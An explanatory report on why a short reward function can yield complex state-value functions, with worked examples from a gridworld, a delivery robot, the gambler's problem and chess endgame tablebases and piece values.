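# Why a simple reward function can produce a very complex utility function over states of the world

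## States, histories, rewards and utilities

"Win the game" is a short rule, but for a chess player who thinks ahead, it determines how good every position is. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives a chess program a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. This rule includes no penalty for an exposed king, but a position with an exposed king is still bad because it makes a loss more likely.

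A reward function is the standard way to set a goal in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Together with how the world works, the reward function determines a second function, which gives how good it is for the world to be in each possible state. The reward function may fit on one line while the second function is very hard to write down, compute, or recognise as a product of the first. How far this is true depends on what "utility" and "complex" mean, and authors use both words in several ways.

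### The basic terms

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, uses a board four squares wide and three high, with a wall on one of the inner squares. An agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit with a reward of +1, the square just beneath it is an exit with a reward of −1, and every other square gives a reward of −0.04 per step. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

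| Term | Meaning | Example on the board |
|---|---|---|
| State | A full description of the world at one moment, as far as the model goes | The square the agent stands on |
| Action | Something the agent can choose to do in a state | Try to move up |
| Transition model | The rule that gives the probability of each next state, for every state and action | 0.8 for the intended square, 0.1 for each side |
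| History (some authors say trajectory) | A whole sequence of states and actions | Up, up, right, right, right, and out at +1 |
| Reward function | A rule that gives a number to each step of a history | −0.04 on ordinary squares, +1 and −1 at the exits |
| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | With γ = 0.9, the +1 exit counts for 0.729 from three steps away |
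| Return | The sum of the rewards along a history, usually with a discount on later ones | Ten steps at −0.04, then +1, make 0.6 (with γ = 1) |
| Policy | A rule that picks an action for every state | "In the bottom row, go left" |

If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t .$$

Sutton and Barto require a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A photograph of a chessboard doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't show whether the king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.

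The discount factor is partly a technical convenience. If a history never ends, the plain sum of its rewards is usually infinite, and two infinite sums can't be ranked. With γ below 1 and no reward larger than $R_{max}$, the return can't exceed $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9. A history that stops at a fixed time has a finite sum even without discounting. Decision theorists call this case a finite horizon, and it can change what the agent should do. If the agent starts in the bottom row, third square from the left, and has three moves, its only chance of reaching the +1 exit is to go straight up, past the −1 exit. If it has a hundred moves, it does better to take the long way round.

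A small change to the rule can also alter behaviour all over the board. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the best policy from that same square is to take the long way round. Russell and Norvig find that the agent should risk the shortcut if the penalty is between 0.085 and about 0.43. Above about 1.63, it should head for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. If the penalty is less than about 0.022, an agent beside the −1 exit should keep walking into the wall until it happens to slip the right way, because that is the only move with no chance of ending at −1.

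### Three things called utility

In decision theory, a utility is a number assigned to an outcome, and the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The utility function therefore depends on what counts as an outcome.

An outcome can be a whole history. A utility over histories assigns one number to each complete sequence, and that number may depend on anything in the sequence, including the order of events. The return is an unusually simple utility over histories because each step contributes to it separately. In the textbook chapter *Decision Processes*, Poole and Mackworth describe rewards as a way to factor utility through time.

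An outcome can instead be the last state alone. A utility function over such outcomes, called an end-state utility, ignores how the world got there. John Wentworth illustrates this with a game in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player may add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. A move that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Only the final number counts, and in the simplest version the player scores that many points.

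The state value, written V*, is different from both. It is the expected return from a state onward if the agent acts optimally:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, G \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow policy } \pi \,\right].$$

In Wentworth's game with one turn left, the number 97 has an end-state utility of 97 but a state value of 99, because the player can still add 2. At the same point, the state values of 30, 31 and 32 are 60, 94 and 34. Although the scoring rule is smooth, the state values jump from one number to the next.

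The same thing happens on Russell and Norvig's board. All nine ordinary squares have a reward of −0.04. Their state values, with γ = 1, run from 0.388 in the bottom right corner, under the −1 exit, to 0.918 next to the +1 exit, with 0.705 at the start. (The Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states reachable from it, is what makes these numbers computable.)

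V* can be called a utility because an agent on this board that knows V* can act optimally for its whole future by looking only one step ahead and picking the action with the highest expected V* for the next state. In the introduction to the same textbook, Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be no values. But agents choose actions by values, which are much harder to determine than rewards.

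The claim that a simple reward function can produce a complex utility function is mainly about V*. It would be false for utility over histories, whatever the return, because a return only adds a sum to the reward function. It would also be empty for end-state utility, which is the rule the designer started from.

Confusing the three senses has contributed to many disputes. Some people hold that any behaviour maximises some utility function, while others hold that maximising utility is a demanding standard. Often both sides are right, but about different functions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives an example. Suppose that an agent can get from any state to any other in one step, and that it always stays where it is. The only end-state utility function that makes this behaviour optimal is the trivial one that rates all states equally. Many utility functions over histories also make it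 optimal, such as one that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent stays put and 0 to all others. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), finds the same ambiguity in a disagreement between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah.

People also disagree about how to fix this. A comment in the discussion of *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* recommends talking about rewards instead of utilities, because rewards are about sequences of decisions from the start. A reply under Wentworth's post takes the opposite view, that people have used "reward function" so loosely that it arguably no longer has a clear meaning. The December 2025 post *Two notions of a goal* still distinguishes the states an agent tries to reach from the measure by which it rates states.

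This report does not use "utility" in the loose sense of Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward*, where it means whatever goal a trained system actually pursues. Mikulik imagines an agent that gets reward for reaching the exit of a maze, where the exit door is red in every training maze. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent might competently make its way to the red objects instead. He considers it an open question what "utility" should mean for such an agent. V* doesn't depend on the answer, because the reward function and the world determine it, whether or not any trained agent pursues it.

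### When a reward function and a utility function are equivalent

Reinforcement learning researchers work with rewards, while decision theorists work with utilities. In *Utility versus reward function*, Stuart Armstrong proves that the two are equivalent for finite horizons but only partly equivalent for infinite ones.

He defines both terms broadly. A reward may depend on everything the agent has done and observed so far. A utility function assigns a number to each possible "world", which includes the agent's full history. For a finite horizon, a reward function can be converted to a utility function by assigning each world the total reward along its history. A utility function can be converted to a reward function by making the reward at each step equal to the change in the agent's expected utility, calculated as if it would follow some fixed reference policy from then on. In both conversions,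 maximising reward and maximising utility lead to the same policies.

When there is no last step, every bounded reward function with discounting still has a matching bounded utility function. A bounded utility function has a matching reward function provided that the agent's actions in the far future eventually stop mattering much to the utility. Even then, the matching rewards may grow without limit.

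Armstrong's example of failure is a utility of 1 if the agent chooses action A forever and 0 if it ever chooses B. If the reference policy is "always choose B", expected utility is zero after every history, so every reward is zero and the agent has no reason to choose A. This counterexample seems weaker than it first appears, because it defeats the recipe only with that reference policy. A reward of −1 for the first B would produce the right behaviour. A utility of 1 for choosing A infinitely often is a harder case. No finite run of choices affects this utility, but a discounted sum of bounded rewards depends almost entirely on a finite run, so no such sum can single out the right histories.

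Armstrong's worlds contain histories, so his result shows an equivalence between rewards and utility over histories. It doesn't justify replacing a reward function with a utility function over end states, or with V*. The result also assumes an agent that calculates every probability exactly.

Letting rewards depend on the whole past is a permissive assumption. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine what is needed for rewards to depend only on the latest step. If an agent's preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, they fit some utility function. The reward for a step can then be defined as the increase in utility it brings, but the agent needs a complete memory of the history to calculate it. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the agent's preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom.

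Suppose a fair coin decides between a holiday and a dental appointment, and a dull train ride has to come before one of them. Without discounting, the axiom requires the agent not to care which one the ride comes before. Someone who would rather have the ride before the dentist, to put off the appointment, violates the undiscounted axiom, though a version with a discount factor may fit their preferences. If the axiom holds, the utility of a history equals the reward for its first step plus the discount factor times the utility of the rest. The rule "win the game" has this restricted form if the state includes the result.

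Armstrong adds that utility functions are most useful to a designer who knows the ideal outcome, while reward functions are most useful to one who knows the best local moves. Sutton and Barto advise against using rewards to teach local moves. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game, so the reward should convey what the designer wants and not how to get it. Designers who follow this advice will write short reward functions, and the policy or the values will have to contain all the knowledge of how to win.

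### Two measures of complexity

The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, however long the program runs. The string "ab" repeated sixteen times has a short description, while a string of thirty-two random letters and digits almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes the description length by at most a fixed amount. Showing a short program is enough to prove that a description length is small. Proving that one is large is harder, because no program can compute description length in general, and above a certain threshold of complexity, no proof exists that a particular string is that complex, even though most strings are.

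Representation complexity is the size of the circuit or network needed to compute a function quickly. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) measures it with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly how long the circuit takes when all gates work in parallel. The paper holds the depth constant and examines how fast the size must grow with the number of inputs. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) also considers computing time and neural networks with a fixed number of layers.

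The digits of pi show how the two measures can differ. The digits look like noise, but their description length is small because a program of a few lines can print as many of them as we want. The program is little help in finding the trillionth digit, though, because the known methods take a long calculation, and the obvious way to answer immediately is to keep a table with a trillion entries.

There might always be a shortcut for pi that nobody has noticed, but parity has been proven to have none for circuits of constant depth. Suppose several switches control a lamp, and flipping any one of them turns it on or off. Whether the lamp is lit depends on whether an odd number of switches is up. This rule is short and works for any number of switches, but a constant-depth circuit needs exponentially many gates to compute it, as Zhu and colleagues recall from a theorem of the 1980s. If the depth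 may grow, the difficulty disappears, because a device can go through the switches one by one and keep track of odd or even. The complexity of representing a function therefore always depends on how much time is allowed to compute it.

Storing results can sometimes save that time. Wentworth gives the example of the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A program that applies this definition literally is only a few lines long, but it calls itself about 2.7 million times to compute entry 30 because it keeps recomputing the same smaller entries. If it stores each result the first time, it has to compute only 31. Similarly, a stored value function lets an agent look up how good a state is instead of replanning the rest of its future at every move.

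Which of the two measures matters depends on the task. An observer trying to recover "win the game" from a table of values wants those values to have a short description. An engineer who wants a network to output the values within a millisecond needs a small circuit, and values with a short description may still require a large one.

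## A delivery robot: computing the value of every state from one reward

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. It gets a reward of 1 on entering Customer and 0 for every other move, and the discount factor is 0.9. From Depot it can drive to Lane or to Bridge. Lane leads to Yard, and Yard leads to Customer. From Bridge the robot drives straight to Customer with probability 0.8 and slides off into River with probability 0.2. The trip ends at Customer or in River.

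Entering Depot, Lane, Bridge or Yard earns nothing, so the reward rule doesn't distinguish between them. To deliver the parcel, the robot still has to determine which of them are better places to be.

### From the reward to the values

The Bellman equation for V*, also called the Bellman optimality equation, is:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\bigr].$$

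Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the transition model's probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The bracket contains the reward for that move plus the discounted value of the state the robot ends up in. The sum averages over the possible results of an action, and the maximum picks the best action.

This looks circular, since working out one value requires other values. But the trip has an end, and nothing more can happen after it. Backward induction starts there and works towards the beginning, always taking a state whose successors already have values:

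1. Customer and River have value 0, because the trip is over and no more reward can come.
2. Yard has value 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.
3. Bridge has value 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.
4. Lane has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
5. Depot has the larger of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 (by Lane) and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 (by Bridge), so its value is 0.81 and the robot should take the lane.

| Place | Reward on entering | State value |
|---|---|---|
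| Depot | 0 | 0.81 |
| Lane | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0.8 |
| Yard | 0 | 1 |
| Customer | 1 | 0 |
| River | 0 | 0 |

Customer is the only place with a reward, and yet its value is 0, because the robot has already collected the reward by the time it is there. Yard has no reward and the highest value. Customer and River even have the same value, although one is the purpose of the trip and the other is a disaster. The difference between them lies in the reward for getting there, so a robot on the bridge has to count the reward for the next move as well as the value of the next state. (With a different convention, which pays the reward for being at Customer instead of for entering it, Customer would have value 1 and Yard 0.9. The choice of route would be the same.)

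Backward induction needs an order in which to compute the states' values. If the robot could also turn round on the bridge and go back to Depot, no such order would exist, because the values of Depot and Bridge would depend on each other. The usual remedy is value iteration, which starts with any guess, applies the equation to all states at once, and repeats. If the first guess is 0 everywhere, the first sweep gives Yard 1 and Bridge 0.8. The second gives Lane 0.9 and Depot 0.72, and the third raises Depot to 0.81, after which the values stop changing.

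The intermediate value of 0.72 is correct for a robot with only two moves left, which can't reach Customer via the lane in time. In general, if every value starts at zero, the values after $k$ sweeps are correct for a robot with $k$ moves left. When γ is below 1, each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the method works with loops and from any starting guess.

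### The same reward in a different world

Now suppose somebody repairs the bridge, so that the robot gets across with probability 0.95. The reward rule stays the same, but the value of Bridge rises to 0.95, which is higher than the value of Lane, and the value of Depot rises to 0.855. The robot should now take the bridge.

If the bridge instead stays in its old condition and γ is lowered to 0.7, Bridge still has value 0.8, because the reward is only one move away, but Lane falls to 0.7. The robot should take the bridge again, this time because the lower γ discounts later rewards more heavily.

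| | Bridge 0.8, γ = 0.9 | Bridge 0.95, γ = 0.9 | Bridge 0.8, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lane | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bridge | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Depot | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.56 |
| Best route | Lane | Bridge | Bridge |

Lane's value is always γ, and Bridge's value is always the probability $p$ of getting across. The lane is therefore the better route exactly when γ is greater than $p$. Neither number appears in the rule "1 on entering Customer", so the rule determines which of two places is better only when combined with a transition model and a discount factor.

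If $p$ and γ are both 0.9, the two routes tie. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves two things that bear on this case. The values are stable: if no reward changes by more than ε, no value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε here. The best policy isn't stable, because where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either of them the only best one. Add a reward of 0.001 for driving onto the bridge, and Depot's value rises only from 0.81 to 0.811. But the robot now has to take the bridge every time, and one parcel in ten ends up in the river. (Xu's own concern is language models, where a reward for the right final answer can leave many different lines of reasoning tied.)

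### What a key is worth

If we add a locked gate to the repaired bridge, a robot without the key can drive up to the gate, but from there it can only turn back to Depot. The robot's location no longer fully describes its situation, so each state must also include whether the robot has the key.

| Place | With the key | Without the key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.045 |
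| Bridge | 0.95 | 0.729 | 0.221 |
| Lane | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Yard | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The key has gained value, although the reward rule doesn't mention keys. How much depends on where the robot is and on the bridge. With the old bridge, which the robot gets across on only 80 per cent of attempts, the key would be worth nothing at Depot, because the robot would take the lane with or without it.

If the key is in the depot and picking it up takes one move, fetching it and taking the bridge is worth 0.9 × 0.855, or about 0.77. That is less than the 0.81 the robot gets by driving straight to the lane. So the robot is better off if it already has the key, but it shouldn't spend a move fetching it. It would be hard to guess any of this from the reward rule without doing the calculation.

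Adding the key doubled the number of states from six to twelve. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number, so $n$ such facts make $2^n$ combinations for each place. Ten facts make 1,024 and thirty make more than a billion. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Its world has five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. Even this small description gives 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 states.

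The values become complicated when facts affect the reward through other facts, not simply because there are many states. The gate key may be in a cupboard, the cupboard may need a code, and the code may be with a clerk who works only in the mornings. Each step of backward induction makes the values depend on whatever influences the facts they already depended on. If the thirty facts are instead the colours of thirty parked cars, they don't affect the values, and six numbers still cover every state.

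Koller and Parr (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, consider worlds of this kind, in which each fact depends directly on only a few others and the reward also depends on only a few. They say that the value function usually lacks an equally compact form, because it comes to depend, in no orderly way, on every variable that directly or indirectly influences the reward.

An engineer can then approximate the values with a compact formula, but the approximation can lead to quite wrong actions. In Koller and Parr's example there are four places in a row, with a reward of 1 in each of the two middle ones. The agent can try to go left or right, and one time in ten it goes the opposite way. The best policy is to head for the middle from both sides. Suppose the agent begins with "always go right" and fits a parabola to the values of the four places, giving more weight to places it visits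 more often. It spends 89 per cent of its time at the right-hand end and about a tenth of a per cent at the left-hand end, so the parabola fits poorly on the left and gives the left-hand end a higher value than its neighbour. According to the parabola, the best policy is "always go left". By symmetry, the next fit leads back to "always go right", and the agent alternates between the two policies for ever. Giving all four places equal weight fixes this, and the agent then finds the best policy in two rounds.

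Values can also be complicated when the state is a single number. In *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) analyse a gambler who bets repeatedly on a game with unfavourable odds. He wins or loses his stake each time, and stops when he runs out of money or reaches a target. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, much like the robot's. Without discounting, the value of a sum of money is the gambler's chance of reaching the target from there.

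Suppose the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.4. With half the target in hand, he should stake everything, so the value is 0.4. With a quarter, he has to win twice, so the value is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With three quarters, he either wins at once or falls back to a half, so the value is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The value at every further midpoint is 0.6 times the value of the neighbour below plus 0.4 times the value of the neighbour above. If the gambler can hold any fraction of the target, there are always more midpoints to fill in, and the curve is a fractal in which each piece between two neighbouring points is a scaled copy of the whole. The curve climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues show that no combination of the usual elementary functions can express it.

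Like the digits of pi, the curve in this example is complicated but has a short description. Its exact formula is one line long and uses the binary digits of the gambler's share of the target. One of the best policies is also very simple: the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. But the kinds of function that engineers usually fit to values can't reproduce the curve exactly. If they approximate it with $N$ flat steps, for example, the average error can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/$N$.

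### Values as stored results

Backward induction computed Lane's value once, stored it as 0.9, and used it to compute Depot's value without following the road from Lane to Customer again. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* treats state values in general as a cache, a store of results like this one. We can then ask how anyone could tell if an agent's stored values were wrong, as people also ask about computer memory.

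Suppose entries 4, 5 and 6 in a stored list of Fibonacci numbers read 3, 5 and 11. Since 3 + 5 isn't 11, we can tell that the list contains an error without recomputing it. Wentworth calls a cache coherent if every small group of entries satisfies the relation that should hold between them. If the list is coherent and its first two entries are right, then every entry is right.

For state values, the relation is the Bellman equation. In Wentworth's number game, which has ten turns and a score for the final number, a player who holds 23 can have 23, 25, 22 or 70 after the next move. The stored value of 23 at time 5 must therefore equal the largest of the four stored values at time 6. Only the values at the end are checked against the scores, so the checks for all earlier turns are the same whatever the scores are. Someone who knows the rules but not the scores can run these earlier checks,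 and a table of values that fails one is wrong for every possible way of scoring the final number.

One wrong entry in the table can make the delivery robot choose a worse route. Suppose an error changes Lane's value from 0.9 to 0.5 in the original world. Two checks now fail. Lane should be 0.9, which is 0.9 times Yard's value, and Depot should be 0.9 times the larger of 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.72 and not the stored 0.81. A robot at Depot that follows the table will take the bridge and lose one parcel in five. The damage here comes from avoiding the corrupted entry, whereas Wentworth writes that corrupted values do damage when the agent's path runs into them.

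He thinks people's values can be corrupted in this way too. People learn from experience what serves their ends, but they also adopt values directly from others, as when somebody tells them that broccoli is healthy. A catchy idea can include the belief that spreading it is very important. Someone who absorbs that belief will spread the idea, whether or not doing so serves any of their other goals.

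Passing all the checks guarantees correct values only if something ties the table to the rewards. In the number game the final scores do this, and in a world without a last step a discount factor below 1 is enough. Wang and colleagues' gambler shows what can happen without either. If he may stake any fraction of his money and there is no discounting, a table that gives the value 1 to every sum above zero and below the target passes every check, even though it absurdly implies that a gambler with one cent is certain to win. The table passes because he can always stake so little that he still has some money if he loses, and the table gives that smaller sum the value 1 too, so each wrong entry is supported by others that are just as wrong.

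An agent may have no table of values, so Wentworth also asks when a policy is consistent with some coherent table. For example, an agent might swap whatever it starts with, trading a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie. If it always picks the option with the higher value and chooses at random when two are equal, then a carrot must be worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza. No table can satisfy all three conditions. If the agent can break ties in any way, a table fits only if it gives all three foods the same value. With enough cycles like this, the only utility function over end states that fits the policy is one that rates every state equally.

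Wentworth points out some of the argument's limits himself. It doesn't cover chance or approximation, although he expects an approximate version to hold. It also applies only to agents that care about how things end. A comment under the post gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably all along. Bob fits neither side of the contrast the post seems to draw between pure optimisers of the distant future and things like rocks.

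### From values back to a reward

If rewards can come at every step and not only at the end, most of the constraints on a table of values disappear. Wentworth remarks that for any set of values, some step-by-step reward produces them. In reply to a reader's question, he gives a formula, which has a short derivation.

Take any numbers $V(s)$, with 0 for the states where the trip ends, and look for rewards that make them the state values. Write $r(s,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in state $s$. The Bellman equation then requires

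$$V(s) = \max_a \bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] \,\bigr].$$

The simplest way to satisfy it is to make the bracket equal to $V(s)$ for every action, which means

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

The maximum of equal numbers is that number, so the equation holds in every state. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the chosen numbers are the state values for this reward.

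Suppose we want Lane to have the value 0.5 while Yard keeps the value 1. The move from Lane to Yard then needs a reward of 0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, which could represent a toll. The number that looked like an error in the previous table is now correct because the reward is different. Wentworth's comment reverses the subtraction, so it subtracts Lane's value from the discounted value of Yard. That would give the move a reward of +0.4 and raise Lane's value to 1.3. The mistake doesn't affect his claim.

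To keep Depot at 0.81 despite the toll, the formula gives a reward of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 for driving to Lane and 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.09 for driving to Bridge. Both routes are then worth 0.81. As a side effect, the construction leaves the agent indifferent between all its actions in every state. We can break the tie without changing any state value. If we lower the reward for driving to Bridge from 0.09 to 0, that route is worth only 0.72 and the robot prefers the lane. Lowering the reward for driving to Lane instead would send the robot over the bridge.

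So if rewards may depend on actions, a complete table of state values doesn't determine what the agent does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a precise version of this for agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random. For any state values and any policy that gives every action some probability, exactly one reward function produces both. Their formula for it is the one above plus a term that reduces the reward for each action, with larger reductions for less probable actions. The result is plausible because the number of rewards matches the number of values and probabilities that can be chosen freely. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The policy accounts for $n(k-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the state values account for the other $n$.

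*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a fixed policy, rewards that depend only on the agent's current state correspond one to one with value functions. The same holds for an agent that acts optimally, whose reward in state $s$ must be $V(s)$ minus γ times the largest expected value it can reach in one move. For the robot's original values, this formula gives 0 at Depot and Lane, 1 at Yard and 0.8 at Bridge, which are the expected rewards for leaving those places under the original rule.

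Some reward can always produce a given complicated value function, but the reward that the formula returns may be as complicated as the values. For a fixed finite world and discount factor, one short program computes the values from the rewards on states, and another computes the rewards from the values. The description lengths of the two can therefore differ by no more than the length of these programs and of the description of the world. If the world and the reward both have short descriptions, so do the values, however irregular they look and however long they take to compute. A table of a billion values chosen at random also comes from some reward, but that reward is almost certainly not much shorter to write down than the table.

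## Chess: a one-line reward and a value for every position

The whole reward function for chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. To get from there to the value of a position, we need to know how the pieces move and how the opponent will reply. Suppose that the opponent plays perfectly, that we take White's side, and that there is no discounting. The Bellman equation then becomes

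$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the result} & \text{if the game is over in } s,\\ \max_{s'} V^*(s') & \text{if White is to move},\\ \min_{s'} V^*(s') & \text{if Black is to move}, \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ runs over the positions one move away. (Here the reward is for being in a finished position, not for entering it.)

Every position therefore has a value of exactly 1, 0 or −1. Nobody knows the value of the starting position. Most people expect it to be 0, and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, provides some evidence for this. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet et al., 2020) reports that the program drew more of its games against itself when it had more time per move. White's average score, with a draw counted as half a point, was 51.8 per cent at one second per move and 50.8 per cent at one minute.

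### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase lists the exact value of every possible arrangement of a given small set of pieces. Programs build it by backward induction from checkmate.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and Black is to move. Black's king can move only to b8 or d8. White then mates by moving the queen to b7 in the first case or d7 in the second. The program starts by marking the checkmates as wins for White. It then marks the positions where White can checkmate in one move, and then the position with Black's king on c8, because both of Black's moves lead to marked positions. It repeats this process until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions change which pieces are on the board, so the program needs the tables for the resulting positions first.

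| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Storage in the Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

The tables for up to seven pieces are complete and free to download. *Op1*, a February 2026 post on the blog of the free chess site Lichess, announces a further 63 TiB of tables for eight-piece positions in which at least one white and one black pawn block each other's path on the same file. These make up only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. Lichess doesn't expect a full eight-piece set soon, although a programmer in the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* is working on software to make one, with single data files of around 5 TB.

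The values aren't random. The seven-piece tables take about a third of a bit per position, while naming one of three results without any compression takes about 1.6 bits. But the five-piece tables also take about a third of a bit per position, so the storage grows roughly as fast as the number of positions. Other ways of storing the tables haven't changed this much. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, tried decision trees, decision diagrams and a method that simplifies logical formulas. Syzygy was still the most compact format, and also the slowest at looking up a position. (A short program can regenerate all the tables, but it has to repeat the whole calculation.)

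A player who knows only which positions are won may still fail to win, by moving back and forth between them. Tablebases therefore also store a distance. Some store the number of moves to checkmate, and the new eight-piece tables store the number of moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. Syzygy counts the moves to the next capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without either. With a discount factor below 1, the values themselves would reflect distance, since a mate in five moves would be worth more than a mate in fifty.

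Exact values can contradict what experienced players expect. In a game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky in 2000, White had a king, two pawns and one other piece, and Black had a king, two pawns and a bishop. White's pawns were on g2 and h3, and Black's were on g7 and h5. Players normally expect a draw in such endings if Black's bishop moves on squares of the same colour as the corner behind the h-pawn. Beliavsky had such a bishop, but the tablebase shows that White could have won. Nobody has offered a simple rule that separates this position from similar positions that are draws.

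In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could draw on move 66 only by moving the bishop to the corner square h1. Proving this took about thirty years, according to Lichess, but the new tables give the answer immediately.

### Piece values

Human players can't memorize terabytes of values, so they count material. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, a scale that goes back to the Modenese School of the eighteenth century. None of these numbers appears in the reward. A queen is worth a lot because a player with an extra queen usually wins.

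Even the Lichess server uses material to predict which side is winning. When the prediction is correct, the server can skip a second lookup in the eight-piece tables. It used to count the material on the current board, but now it looks one move ahead before counting.

Five numbers can't summarise trillions of values without losing a great deal. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, measure how much. They define the value of a piece in a particular position as the change in a chess engine's evaluation when the piece is taken off the board:

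$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x).$$

Here $E(P)$ is the evaluation of position $P$ by the engine Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. Tang and colleagues computed about 12 million of these values from grandmaster games and trained networks to predict them. The average error was 0.78 pawns for a network given only the type, colour and square of a piece, and 0.65 pawns for a network also given a compressed description of the whole board.

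The networks gave different values to two black bishops, each on g7 in a different position. White's pawns shut in the first bishop, and the network with the whole board valued it at 4.5 pawns. The second was helping to attack a pawn on c3, and the same network valued it at 9.5. The simpler network valued both at 5.4. Stockfish's evaluations are estimates, so even a perfect prediction of them wouldn't give the exact value function.

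### The same reward under different rules

If piece values come from the reward together with the rules of movement, they should change when the rules change, even if the reward stays the same. Experiments by Tomašev and colleagues test this, although they were mainly meant to find more interesting versions of chess. The team made nine small changes to the rules and trained AlphaZero from scratch for each version, with the same settings and a million training steps. Each trained system then played 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move.

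To estimate the piece values, they predicted the result of a game from nothing but the difference in the number of pieces:

$$g(s) = \tanh\left(w_0 + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q\right).$$

Each $d$ is the number of pieces of one type (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens) that the player to move has, minus the number the opponent has. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The weights $w$ were chosen to minimise the squared difference between the prediction and the game's actual result, and then divided by the weight of a pawn.

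| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns can also move back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can always move two squares ("Torpedo") | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways one square | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

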